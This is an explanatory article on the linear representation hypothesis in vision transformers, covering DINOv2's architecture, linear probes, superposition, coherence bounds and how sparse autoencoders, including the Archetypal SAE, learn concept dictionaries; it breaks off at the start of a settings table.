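# The linear representation hypothesis and its limits in vision transformers

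## What a vision transformer computes and what a concept dictionary is

According to the linear representation hypothesis, each of the long vectors of numbers inside a neural network is a sum of a few fixed directions, and each direction stands for one concept, such as fur, shadow, or the left side of a picture. The hypothesis matters in practice because sparse autoencoders, a common tool for finding out what a network represents, search for such directions. For images, much of the evidence comes from DINOv2, a vision transformer that Meta released in 2023. To judge whether directions describe such a network well, we need a rough idea of what the network computes.

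### From one image to 261 vectors

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors. Transformers were first used for language, where each vector stands for a word or part of a word. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the same design to images with as few changes as possible, cutting each image into square patches and treating each patch like a word.

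The model DINOv2-B (B stands for the "base" size) splits a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which gives 16 rows of 16, or 256 patches. Each patch holds 588 colour values (14 × 14 pixels in three colours), and a learned linear map turns these into a vector of 768 numbers. The model then adds a second learned vector that depends only on the patch's position in the grid, because the patch's pixels don't indicate that position. The result is a token, and a token's vector at a given layer is its activation.

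The model adds five tokens to the 256 patch tokens. One is the class token, which starts from the same learned vector for every image. Its final state serves as a summary of the image. The other four are register tokens, which also start from learned vectors and correspond to no patch, and which the model discards at the output.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reported that in large vision transformers, about 2% of the output patch tokens were roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens were mostly in uniform background, on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. Darcet and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the network had discarded the local content of redundant patches and reused the space for information about the whole image. When they gave the network spare tokens, called registers, for that purpose, the outliers disappeared.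 Among the DINOv2 models, they had found outliers only in the Large size and above, but the base model received registers too. *ViT-5* (2026), a recent redesign of the architecture, still includes four registers by default.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the version of DINOv2-B with registers and supplies a large share of the evidence on the hypothesis in vision. For every image, the model produces 256 + 1 + 4 = 261 vectors of 768 numbers at each layer.

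### What happens in a layer

DINOv2-B has 12 layers, each consisting of an attention block followed by a feedforward block. The layer count comes from the default configuration in Hugging Face's *DINOv2* documentation and matches the original base-size vision transformer. The architecture table in the DINOv2 paper lists 18 layers, apparently by mistake.

Attention is the only step at which tokens exchange information. A layer of DINOv2-B has 12 attention heads working side by side, and each head computes three short vectors of 64 numbers from every token: a query, a key and a value. To update one token, the head multiplies that token's query with the keys of all 261 tokens, its own included, and obtains 261 scores. A function called the softmax then exponentiates each score and divides by the total, which gives 261 positive weights that sum to one. The head's output for the token is the average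 of all the values under those weights:

y = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α₂₆₁v₂₆₁, with every α positive and α₁ + α₂ + … + α₂₆₁ = 1.

Suppose there are only three tokens, with values (10, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0), and the weights are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The output is then (7, 2). No weights could give (12, 0), because a weighted average of the three values never lies outside the triangle they form.

The 12 heads have separate queries, keys and values, so they can weight the same tokens differently. Each head's average passes through its own learned matrix, which projects it from 64 numbers back to 768, and the layer adds up the 12 results. Fel and colleagues later base their rival to the linear hypothesis on this sum of projected averages.

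The feedforward block handles each token separately. It expands the token's 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each, and maps the result back to 768.

Neither block overwrites the token it works on. Its output is added to the vector already there, as the two update rules of Dosovitskiy and colleagues show:

z′ = z + Attention(LN(z))

z″ = z′ + Feedforward(LN(z′))

Here z is the token's vector when it enters the layer, and z″ is its vector when it leaves. LN is layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. It applies only to the copy that a block reads, so it leaves the running vector unchanged.

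Over 12 layers, the rules make a token's final activation a sum of 25 vectors: the starting vector, 12 attention outputs and 12 feedforward outputs. This makes it natural to look for concepts that also add up to the activation, but it doesn't show that the activation is a sum of concepts. Each of the 25 vectors comes from a part of the network, and a single attention block may add information about colour, position and object category at once.

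### Training without labels, and reading the result

Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) trained DINOv2 on 142 million images without captions or class names. They used pictures from curated collections such as ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, and added similar images selected from 1.2 billion collected from the web.

Training compares two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The two copies receive different crops of the same image, and training adjusts the student so that the output from its class token matches the teacher's. Training also hides some patches from the student but not from the teacher, and adjusts the student to match the teacher's outputs at those positions. Both comparisons use scores over a large set of learned prototypes, which matter later for the convex-mixture account. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's, so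 the targets it provides don't come from outside labels either. Another term in the objective pushes the class-token vectors of different images apart, so that they spread over the available space.

Oquab and colleagues trained their largest model, with 1.1 billion parameters, in this way. They trained the base-size model by distillation, in which a small network learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one, this time with no patches hidden. The geometry of the base model's activations may therefore partly reflect the larger network as well as the images.

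To find out what such activations contain, researchers commonly use a linear probe. They freeze the network, collect its activations for a set of labelled images, and train a single linear map from activations to labels. Because the map is so simple, any information it uses must already be in the activations in an accessible form. Probes on the base model without registers correctly classified 84.5% of ImageNet's validation images, which span 1,000 classes. Oquab and colleagues reported the best validation score from many probe settings, so the figure is slightly inflated, but guessing would score 0.1%.

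Darcet and colleagues also used probes to explain the overlong tokens, which held less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did and much more about the whole image. In the largest DINOv2 model, a probe recovered a patch's exact position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary token and 22.8% of the time from an overlong one. A classifier given a single token identified the type of aircraft in an image 17.1% of the time with an ordinary token and 79.1% of the time with an overlong one.

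A probe for one class is a list of 768 weights. It scores an activation by multiplying each entry by the corresponding weight, summing the products and adding a constant. The weights form a vector in the same space as the activation, so every successful probe identifies a direction along which a property can be read. This is evidence for a modest kind of linearity, but it does not show that the network's later layers extract the property in the same way, or that the activation consists only of such directions.

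### Why neurons will not do

Fel and colleagues give three reasons against looking for concepts in single neurons instead of directions. A neuron here loosely means one of the 768 numbers in an activation, so neuron 212 might stand for fur and neuron 213 for water. The reasons come from earlier work, and Fel and colleagues do not test them on DINOv2 itself.

Neurons tend to be polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds strongly to several unrelated things, so its value alone is not enough to tell which of them is present. The choice of axes is also somewhat arbitrary. Because the blocks read and write the running vector through learned matrices, one could rotate every vector and adjust the matrices to compensate, and the network would behave almost the same (layer normalisation prevents exact equivalence). Each neuron would then represent something else. Finally, with one concept per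 neuron, DINOv2-B could hold at most 768 concepts in a token, which seems too few for a model whose activations can be used to separate 1,000 ImageNet classes, estimate depth and outline objects.

None of the three objections applies to directions. A direction can involve many neurons at once, a rotation of the axes leaves it intact because it turns with everything else, and a space has far more directions than axes.

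### Dictionaries and convex combinations in the plane

The vocabulary for working with directions fits into two dimensions. Imagine a network with two neurons and three concepts, fur, grass and water, whose directions point from the centre of a circle to three evenly spaced places on its rim:

| Concept | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 |
| Grass | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Water | −0.5 | −0.87 |

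Both neurons here are polysemantic. The first responds to all three concepts and has the same activation for grass and water, even though the three directions are distinct.

The usual measure of how closely two directions agree is their cosine, which is the sum of the vectors' entry-by-entry products divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles (orthogonal ones) and −1 for opposites. Any two of the three concepts above have a cosine of −0.5. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) compares what four trained registers in the Large version of DINOv2 jointly contribute to the other tokens through attention with what one specially constructed token contributes. The cosine was 0.834, so the single token reproduced most of the effect, at least in direction.

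A dictionary is a list of vectors used to rebuild activations, and each vector in it is an atom. An activation's code is the list of coefficients for how much of each atom goes into it. With the three concepts as atoms, the code (0, 2, 0) means "grass, at strength two" and rebuilds the activation (−1, 1.73). A code is sparse if most of its entries are zero. The dictionary that Fel and colleagues learned for DINOv2-B has 32,000 atoms in a space of 768 dimensions, and the code for one token uses about eight atoms. Nearly all of the atoms are spread over many neurons rather than close to a single axis, which gives some support to the case against neurons.

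A second way to describe a point with the same three vectors is as a convex combination, which is a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all convex combinations of some points is their convex hull, which for the three concepts is the triangle with corners at fur, grass and water. An attention head's output is a weighted average of values, so it always lies in the convex hull of those values. Codes with non-negative entries of any size can rebuild every point of the plane, but convex combinations can only produce points in the triangle, so they cannot represent "grass at strength two".

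Inside the triangle, both descriptions work. Mixing the concepts with weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 gives the point (0.25, 0.087). The sparse code (0.3, 0.1, 0) gives exactly the same point, because the three directions sum to zero and subtracting 0.2 from each weight therefore doesn't move the point. In the first description, the token lies between three landmarks and contains some water. In the second, it contains a little fur, less grass and no water. Both reconstruct the activation exactly, so the activation alone is not enough to choose between them.

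Such ambiguities are much harder to see with 768 dimensions and 32,000 atoms. Fel and colleagues' dictionary accounts for more than 88% of the variance in the activations, which is a good but imperfect fit. This raises the question of whether the model is really organised as a dictionary of directions.

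## What the linear representation hypothesis claims

The idea that one vector can hold a sum of separate meanings comes from research on word embeddings, in which a program learns a few hundred numbers for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. A word with several senses still gets a single vector. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, took the example of "tie", which can be a garment, a drawn match or an act of fastening. They argued that its vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a word of its own:

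v(tie) ≈ α₁ v(garment) + α₂ v(draw) + α₃ v(fasten)

In their model of how text arises, each weight is the share of the word's occurrences that carry that sense. The weights are therefore non-negative and sum to one, so this early version of the linear idea described a convex combination.

To test it, they picked random pairs of words, replaced both words in each pair with a single invented word throughout Wikipedia, and trained a vector for the invented word. With ten pairs, the trained vector and the predicted sum had an average cosine similarity of about 0.9. With 30,000 pairs, which covered about 90% of the vocabulary, the cosine was still above 0.7, far more than chance would produce in 300 dimensions.

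For a real word, nobody knows the sense vectors in advance, and infinitely many sums of vectors would equal the word's vector. Arora and colleagues therefore looked for one dictionary of vectors, called atoms, to serve every word. They settled on about 2,000 atoms in 300 dimensions, with at most five per word. Four of the atoms for "tie" lay near words for clothes, sports seasons, goalless matches and electrical wiring, and the fifth, near words for opera singers, was a mistake.

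*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea from words to neural network activations in general and divided it into two properties. Activations are decomposable if we can describe them in terms of features whose meanings don't depend on the values of the other features. They are linear if each feature has a direction and the activation is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. A feature such as "floppy ear" may still depend on the pixels in a very complicated way, because linearity concerns only the step from feature to activation. Elhage and colleagues expected networks to favour this format because a typical layer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a direction in a single step.

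"Toy Models of Superposition" uses the word superposition for when a network represents more features than it has dimensions, and demonstrates it with a very small network. The network was trained to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When every feature was present in every input, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

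Storing more features than dimensions is worthwhile when features are rare, because rare features seldom occur together. If two features are stored in opposite directions and only one is present, the readout for the other is negative, and the network's last step sets negative numbers to zero. The readouts are wrong only when both features are present. Without that last step, the network gains nothing by storing more features than it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues left open how much of this applies to large networks.

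### Three claims under one name

In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) found 165 papers that used the term by the end of 2024 and 612 by December 2025. These papers use it for at least three different claims: that a simple linear map can read a concept from an activation, that adding a vector can change the concept, and that the whole activation is a sparse sum of concept directions.

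Linear probes test the readout claim, and the result can depend heavily on how the concept is defined. The survey by Lee and colleagues describes a study by Nanda and colleagues (2023) of a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes distinguished black stones from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy rose to 99% when they instead distinguished the current player's stones from the opponent's. The survey also describes a study by Reizinger and colleagues (2025), in which linear decoders predicted properties such as an object's size or position from a vision transformer significantly better than chance.

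The steering claim goes further, because a network need not use everything that a probe can find. Park and colleagues (2024) formalized it for language models. They defined a concept through pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen". They then asked whether all such pairs share a subspace, whether a linear probe can measure the concept, and whether adding a vector can change it. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the last condition as a requirement that adding the concept's direction raise the probability that the concept is present. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) treats this kind of linearity as the theoretical basis for steering.

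Park and colleagues showed that a "causal inner product" unifies their three notions. This inner product measures angles so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. The proof covers only the last layer of a language model, just before the model turns activations into word probabilities. DINOv2 does not predict words, so the result does not directly apply to it.

Sparse autoencoders rely on the decomposition claim, which concerns the entire activation, so successful probes alone cannot establish it. Papers differ on what the claim includes. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) requires only that the activation be a linear combination of fixed vectors, and treats superposition as a separate hypothesis. *The Geometry of Concepts* (Li, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) also requires that few coefficients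 be non-zero, but does not require the directions to be nearly orthogonal.

According to *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026), the hypothesis is a family of claims that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we stretch the activation space along one axis, a probe can compensate by shrinking its weight on that axis, so the same information stays readable. But stretching changes the angles between directions, and two atoms that were orthogonal may no longer be. Evidence from probes therefore cannot establish that atoms are nearly orthogonal.

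### The definition for vision models

Fel and colleagues write the decomposition claim for vision models as

a = zD, or in full a = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c.

Here a is an activation with d entries (768 in DINOv2-B), D is a dictionary of c atoms d₁ to d_c, each of length one, and z is the code. The definition adds three conditions:

- Overcompleteness: the dictionary has far more atoms than the space has dimensions (c ≫ d).
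- Quasi-orthogonality: the coherence, which is the largest absolute cosine between two different atoms, is at most some small number ε.
- Sparsity: at most k entries of the code are non-zero, where k is far smaller than c.

The equation restricts what a network's activations can be only if one dictionary serves all of them and each activation needs few of its atoms. Any 768 linearly independent atoms can rebuild every possible activation if the code may use all of them. If each activation could have its own dictionary, one atom would be enough, because that atom could be the activation itself.

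If the representation is overcomplete, the network distinguishes many more concepts than it has dimensions. Enlarging the dictionary beyond 768 atoms should then keep improving the reconstruction at a fixed number of active atoms, and the new atoms should respond to things the old ones don't. If the improvement soon stopped, or the extra atoms were near-copies of old ones, that would count against overcompleteness. The dictionary's size of 32,000 atoms is not evidence either way, because Fel and colleagues chose it before training.

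If activations are sparse, a handful of atoms should reconstruct a token accurately, and adding more should help little. With eight active atoms out of 32,000, the average atom is active on one token in 4,000, or about once in every 15 images. If the error kept falling steadily as the code grew to hundreds of atoms, the activations would not be sparse in this dictionary. The definition limits only the number of active atoms per token, so it allows an atom that is active on every token, even though superposition relies on concepts being rare.

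If atoms are quasi-orthogonal, the cosines between them should cluster closely around zero, even for related concepts. Groups of distinct atoms that point in similar directions would be evidence against quasi-orthogonality, and so would opposite pairs, because the definition uses the absolute cosine. The definition is stricter in this respect than the work that inspired it. The opposite pairs in Elhage and colleagues' small network have an absolute cosine of 1, and the absolute cosines in a regular pentagon are 0.31 and 0.81. Near-orthogonality is only possible when there are many dimensions.

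### Packing 32,000 directions into 768 dimensions

The argument for near-orthogonality starts from the simplest way to measure how much of an atom an activation contains, which is to use the atom's own entries as the weights of a probe. For atom i, this gives

readout = zᵢ + (the sum of zⱼ × cosine between dⱼ and dᵢ, over all other active atoms j).

The first term is the correct answer. The rest is interference, because every other active atom adds an error in proportion to its cosine with atom i. Orthogonal atoms would not interfere, but a 768-dimensional space has only 768 mutually orthogonal directions. The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with the dimension, so a network that tolerates a little interference can store far more concepts. Fel and colleagues compare this to classical problems of spacing points on a sphere. An arrangement with the lowest possible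 coherence is called a Grassmannian frame.

Mathematics sets a limit to how good the arrangement can be. The Welch bound gives the smallest coherence that c unit vectors in d dimensions could have:

μ ≥ √((c − d) / (d(c − 1))) = √(31,232 / (768 × 31,999)) ≈ 0.036.

The expression under the root is the lowest possible average squared cosine over all pairs, and the largest squared cosine cannot be smaller than the average. To reach the bound, every pair would need the same absolute cosine, and such an arrangement may not exist for a given c and d.

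The cosine between two random unit vectors in 768 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√768, again about 0.036, so random directions are already close to optimal for the typical pair. The worst pair has a much larger cosine, because 32,000 vectors form about 512 million pairs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) sets out a standard argument that, among c random vectors in d dimensions, the expected number of pairs with an absolute cosine above μ is at most c² × e^(−dμ²/2). For 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions, this bound falls to one pair at μ ≈ 0.23. A more exact calculation puts the typical maximum nearer 0.22.

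If eight atoms are active, each with strength 1, the correct readout for a ninth, inactive atom is 0.

| Situation | Error on the readout |
|---|---|
| Coherence 0.036, all eight errors at their largest and with the same sign | 0.29 |
| Coherence 0.23, all eight errors at their largest and with the same sign | 1.84 |
| Random directions, typical error | 0.10 |

Only seven other atoms interfere with each of the eight active atoms, so the worst-case interference falls to 0.25 at a coherence of 0.036 and to 1.61 at 0.23. At the lower coherence, active and inactive atoms can always be told apart, because an active atom's reading is at least 0.75 and an inactive atom's is at most 0.29. At the higher coherence, an inactive atom's reading could exceed an active one's.

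In practice, random errors mostly cancel, and the typical error is √8 × 0.036, or about 0.1. The largest false reading among all the inactive atoms would be only about 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would nearly always pick out the right eight. A coherence of 0.23 is therefore much less harmful than in the worst case, provided the large cosines are spread randomly across pairs of atoms.

Readout errors can be large if concepts that occur together also have similar directions. Eight atoms active at strength 1, each with a cosine of 0.2 with a ninth, would give the ninth a false reading of 1.6. Strong atoms can also obscure weak concepts, since a single atom at strength 10 typically adds an error of 0.36 to every other readout. In the dictionary that Fel and colleagues learned from DINOv2, large cosines are more common than they would be if the directions were nearly orthogonal.

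Garg and colleagues also found a gap in the argument. It assumes that a network reads out each concept with that concept's own atom, but the network could use a different vector. For example, the atoms fur = (1, 0) and whiskers = (0.8, 0.6) have a cosine of 0.8. The readout vector (1, −1.33) gives 1 for fur and 0 for whiskers, and (0, 1.67) does the reverse, so both concepts are perfectly readable even though their atoms are far from orthogonal. Garg and colleagues proved that this can work even with many more atoms than dimensions. The atoms can all be strongly correlated with each other, as long as each is nearly orthogonal to the readout vectors of the others.

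Accurate readout without near-orthogonality requires longer vectors. Both readout vectors in the example have a length of 1.67, so they amplify any noise in the activation by two thirds. Garg and colleagues showed that near-orthogonality follows if the readouts are accurate and the atoms and readout vectors all have lengths close to one. Linear representation alone does not imply it.

They also showed that linear readout needs more dimensions than linear representation. If the code can be recovered with an elaborate non-linear procedure, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of active atoms, k. If linear readout has to work for every combination of atoms, it grows roughly with k². Their construction from random directions would need more than 10,000 dimensions to keep the error below 0.5 for 32,000 atoms with eight active. DINOv2-B has only 768 dimensions,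 so if its concepts have random directions, linear readout can be reliable for most combinations but not all.

The same calculations make near-orthogonality weaker evidence that a network has found meaningful concepts. Park and colleagues reported that concepts which can vary independently were orthogonal in a language model. Later work cited in a survey by Lee and colleagues found that random concepts were nearly orthogonal too, as expected in a space with thousands of dimensions.

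### How few is few, and how near is near

The definition requires k to be far below c and ε to be small, but it doesn't specify a value for either, and different choices turn it into very different claims. For 32,000 atoms in 768 dimensions, no dictionary can meet an ε below 0.036, while random directions meet an ε of about 0.23. Lee, Davies and colleagues derive a looser limit, √(20 ln c / d), from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a theorem about compressing points into fewer dimensions. Their limit is 0.52 for a dictionary of this size, and they found that sparse autoencoders for language models often exceed even that. A dictionary with a coherence of 0.4 could therefore count as a success or a failure, depending on the ε chosen.

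The same holds for sparsity. Eight active atoms are few, but 80 would still be only 0.25% of the dictionary, and 768 suitable atoms can reconstruct any activation perfectly. The definition also requires exact equality, which no real dictionary achieves. Fel and colleagues' dictionary leaves up to 12% of the variance unexplained, and defenders and critics of the hypothesis can disagree about whether the remainder is noise or structure that directions fail to capture.

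The hypothesis can also be defended against counterexamples through the definition of "feature". The survey by Lee and colleagues adopts Smith's (2024) distinction between a strong hypothesis, that all features are linear directions, and a weak one, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples, such as days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle. No counterexample can refute the weak version, because one can always say that the feature in question isn't one of the linear ones. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that whether a representation is linear depends on what one counts as a feature. For example, changing the labels took the Othello probes from apparent failure to near-perfect accuracy.

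The survey recommends that researchers make each claim specific by naming the model, layer, feature, data and tolerated error in advance, and by stating whether they claim that the information is readable or that the network uses it. This works well for single concepts, but the decomposition claim concerns all concepts at once and has no list of features to check, so it needs thresholds for the dictionary as a whole. For example, one could claim that at a given layer of DINOv2-B, a dictionary of 32,000 atoms with coherence below 0.25 explains 95% of the variance on new images with at most eight atoms per token. This claim could be false, but one failed training run would not refute it, because training might have missed a better dictionary.

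### Whether the atoms must mean something

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, argue that a dictionary that met all three conditions with strict thresholds would still not confirm the hypothesis, because the conditions are at most necessary. They adopt a formulation by Costa and colleagues (2025) in which each direction corresponds to a concept that humans can interpret. The three conditions do not ensure this, since they concern only the number of atoms, the angles between them and the number active at once.

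Suppose every activation were built from eight of 32,000 random directions, with the eight chosen by an arbitrary calculation on the last digits of the pixel values. The activations would satisfy all three conditions, and a good algorithm might even recover the right directions, but no direction would represent anything a person could recognise in the images.

How much this matters depends partly on the definition. Fel and colleagues do not mention human interpretation in theirs, so any dictionary that meets the three conditions satisfies the hypothesis. Elhage and colleagues deliberately allowed for features that people do not understand, such as a chemical structure that a protein-folding model might discover before scientists do. On that view, the artificial network above is linear even though its atoms are useless to us.

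The objection applies more strongly to how researchers use the hypothesis. They train sparse autoencoders to obtain concepts that people can understand, but they often judge the result by reconstruction error, sparsity or coherence. Chiaburu and colleagues found that such measures did not track a separate score for interpretability. A dictionary can therefore score well on these measures even if nobody can interpret it, so someone has to look at what its atoms respond to.

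## How a sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of visual concepts

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary from a large collection of activations. Its encoder turns each activation into a sparse code, and its decoder rebuilds the activation from that code. Researchers train it by penalising the difference between the original and the rebuilt activation and limiting how many entries of the code can be nonzero, without specifying which concepts it should find.

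### Encoding and rebuilding one activation

The encoder first computes a score for every atom:

sᵢ = uᵢ · (a − b) + βᵢ

Here a is the activation, b is a learned vector near the centre of the data, uᵢ is a list of learned weights for atom i, and βᵢ is a learned offset. The dot is the same multiply-and-add that a linear probe uses. A function called ReLU then replaces negative scores with zero, and a sparsity rule removes most of the positive ones. The result is the code z. None of its entries are negative, so the code can add atoms to an activation but not subtract them.

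The decoder forms a weighted sum of the atoms:

â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_c d_c + b

The loss is the squared distance between the activation a and its rebuilt version â. For each batch of activations, training computes this loss and adjusts the weights, offsets and atoms slightly to lower it.

Suppose a network has three neurons, the dictionary has four atoms, and the sparsity rule keeps the two largest scores. The activation is (2.0, 1.0, −0.1) and b is (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), so a − b is (1.9, 0.7, 0.1). For simplicity, let the offsets be zero and each uᵢ equal its atom. *How a Bilingual LM Becomes Bilingual* (2025), which uses sparse autoencoders to follow a language model through training, also initializes its autoencoders with each uᵢ matching its atom.

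| Atom | Direction | Score | After ReLU | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | (1, 0, 0) | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Grass | (0, 1, 0) | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Water | (0, 0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Shadow | (−0.6, 0, 0.8) | −1.06 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder adds b, 1.9 times fur and 0.7 times grass, which gives (2.0, 1.0, −0.2). Only the third entry is wrong, by 0.1, so the squared error is 0.01.

The next training step would tilt the fur and grass atoms slightly towards the third axis, where the error lies. The water and shadow atoms would not change, because they contributed nothing to the result. Over many steps, the encoder's weights can come to differ from the atoms, which helps when atoms overlap, as fur and whiskers did in the earlier example.

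### Three sparsity rules

The oldest of the common rules is the L1 penalty, which adds λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_c) to the loss, so each unit of activity increases the loss by λ. With λ = 0.4, the best code for the example is (1.7, 0.5, 0, 0). The penalty correctly removes water, but it also lowers fur and grass by 0.2 each, and the squared error rises to 0.09. It sets the number of active atoms only indirectly, so researchers have to try several values of λ to get the sparsity they want. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) gives this as one reason for preferring a rule that fixes the number directly.

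One such rule, TopK, keeps the k largest scores for each activation and leaves their values unchanged, as in the table. Its drawback is that a patch of plain sky gets as many atoms as a patch containing an eye, whiskers and grass.

BatchTopK, described in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), relaxes this by applying the limit to a whole batch. It pools the scores of n activations and keeps the n × k largest. Suppose the example shares a batch with a second activation whose positive scores are 3.0, 1.2 and 0.9. With k = 2, the rule keeps the four largest scores, 3.0, 1.9, 1.2 and 0.9, so the first activation gets one atom and the second gets three. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the rule so that the code for an image doesn't depend on the other images in the batch. The threshold is the average, over batches, of the smallest score kept. Another variant, JumpReLU, learns a separate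 threshold for each atom.

All these rules can leave atoms unused. An atom whose score is negative for every activation never enters a code, and it stays unused because training changes only the atoms in the code. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) counts an atom as dead when it has been inactive for 10 million tokens. An extra loss term trains the dead atoms with the highest scores, and almost none remained dead at the end of training.

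### Why two runs give different dictionaries

Training starts from random atoms, and the loss depends only on how well a sparse code rebuilds the activations. Many dictionaries can rebuild them about equally well with sparse codes. If ears and fur usually occur together, one dictionary might have an atom for ears and another for fur, while a second has one atom for furry ears and another for furry bodies. Both need few atoms per token, and the random initial atoms may determine which dictionary training finds.

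In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured how much an autoencoder's dictionary depends on the random seed. They trained each kind of autoencoder four times on the same activations, changing only the seed. They then paired the atoms of two runs one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, and used that average as a stability score. On DINOv2, a TopK autoencoder scored 0.54. For the second most important rabbit concept in one run, the closest atom in another run had a cosine similarity of 0.58. Changing 5% or 10% of the data had a similar effect to changing the seed.

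Fel, Lubana and colleagues interpret a score near 0.5 to mean that roughly half the concepts reappear in a rerun and the rest are new. But the average would be the same if every atom had a partner at a cosine of about 0.5. Such partners would still be related, since random directions in 768 dimensions have cosines of about 0.04, but a researcher could easily give them different names.

They suggest a cause in the rule that updates the dictionary. If Z holds the codes and A the activations, with one row per token, a training step changes the dictionary in proportion to

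ZᵀA − ZᵀZD

The term ZᵀA pulls each atom towards the activations on which it is active. The term ZᵀZD depends on the current atoms, and so on where they started. Because nothing else ties the atoms to the data, they can drift into regions that contain no activations. This drift can only partly explain the instability, because semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation, an older method that leaves its atoms just as unconstrained, had a stability of 0.93 in the same comparison, although it explained only 67% of the variance.

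### Building atoms from real activations

The Archetypal SAE prevents the drift by requiring every atom to be a weighted average of real activations. This constraint comes from archetypal analysis, a statistical method introduced in 1994. Applying it directly would require a weight for every pair of atom and activation, which is far too many when the training data contain hundreds of millions of tokens.

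Fel, Lubana and colleagues therefore first run k-means, an algorithm that sorts the activations into clusters, and keep only the average of each cluster, its centroid. The dictionary is then

D = SC

where each row of C is a centroid and each row of S holds the weights of the convex combination that forms one atom. An atom with weights of 0.75 and 0.25 on two centroids lies on the line between them, a quarter of the way from the first. Training adjusts S and leaves C fixed, and after each step it sets negative weights to zero and rescales every row to sum to one. Each centroid is an average of activations, so an average of centroids is one too, and every atom stays within the convex hull of the data. The encoder and the sparsity rule can be the same as before.

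The shortcut has a cost, because averages lie inside the cloud of activations and atoms built from them cannot reach its outermost points. The relaxed version adds a small correction:

D = SC + Λ

Each row of Λ moves one atom by at most a distance δ. Fel, Lubana and colleagues standardised the activations, so a typical DINOv2 activation has a length of about 28, and even the largest δ they list, 1, is a small correction. This correction was enough for the reconstruction to match that of an ordinary TopK autoencoder. K-means worked better for picking the points in C than the four other methods they tried, including some that select extreme or unusual activations.

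For DINOv2 with 2,000 atoms, they report:

| Measure | Ordinary TopK | Relaxed archetypal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 89.5% | 89.3% |
| Stability across runs | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Average cosine between an atom and the nearest real activation | 0.45 | 0.94 |

The restriction barely worsens reconstruction and greatly improves agreement between runs. It also raises the coherence from 0.73 to 0.97, which matters for any test of near-orthogonality. The codes in this comparison were 90% zeros, or about 200 active atoms per token, so the figures come from a much less sparse setting than the large DINOv2 dictionary, which has eight active atoms per token.

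Some of the stability may simply come from how the dictionary is initialized. In the published code, each atom starts at the centroid with the same index, so runs that share their centroids also share their starting dictionary. Ordinary autoencoders start from different random atoms. Starting an ordinary autoencoder from the same centroids would show how much the restriction itself contributes. The theorem that Fel, Lubana and colleagues offer in support does not settle this, because even for identical data, its bound allows two dictionaries to differ as much as any two sets of atoms inside the hull could.

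A stable dictionary could still be consistently wrong, so they added two tests against known answers. The plausibility test uses networks that come with a classifier. For each class, it finds the atom that best matches the classifier's own direction for that class, and it averages these matches over all classes. With 32,000 atoms and δ = 1, the relaxed version beat ordinary TopK on all three networks:

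| Network | Ordinary TopK | Relaxed archetypal |
|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| ResNet | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| ConvNeXt | 0.17 | 0.56 |

The advantage depends on the size of the dictionary. With 512 atoms on ConvNeXt, the relaxed version scored 0.12, below ordinary TopK's 0.17. DINOv2 was not among the three networks.

The identifiability test included DINOv2. Fel, Lubana and colleagues generated pictures of objects such as gems, birds and playing cards, and combined them four at a time into collages. Each of the 12 sets had between 9 and 20 objects, and the dictionary had one atom per object. For every object, they found the atom and threshold that best indicated whether the object was in the collage. On DINOv2, the average accuracy was 81% for ordinary TopK, 94% for the relaxed version, and 95% for the strict version, which omits Λ.

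The gap is wider than it looks because each collage contains only four objects, so always answering "absent" would be correct 80% of the time in a set of 20 objects and 56% of the time in a set of nine. But the test gives every method the right number of concepts in advance, which nobody knows for photographs.

### The DINOv2 dictionary

Fel, Wang and colleagues used the archetypal method for their study of DINOv2, with these settings:

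| Setting | Value |
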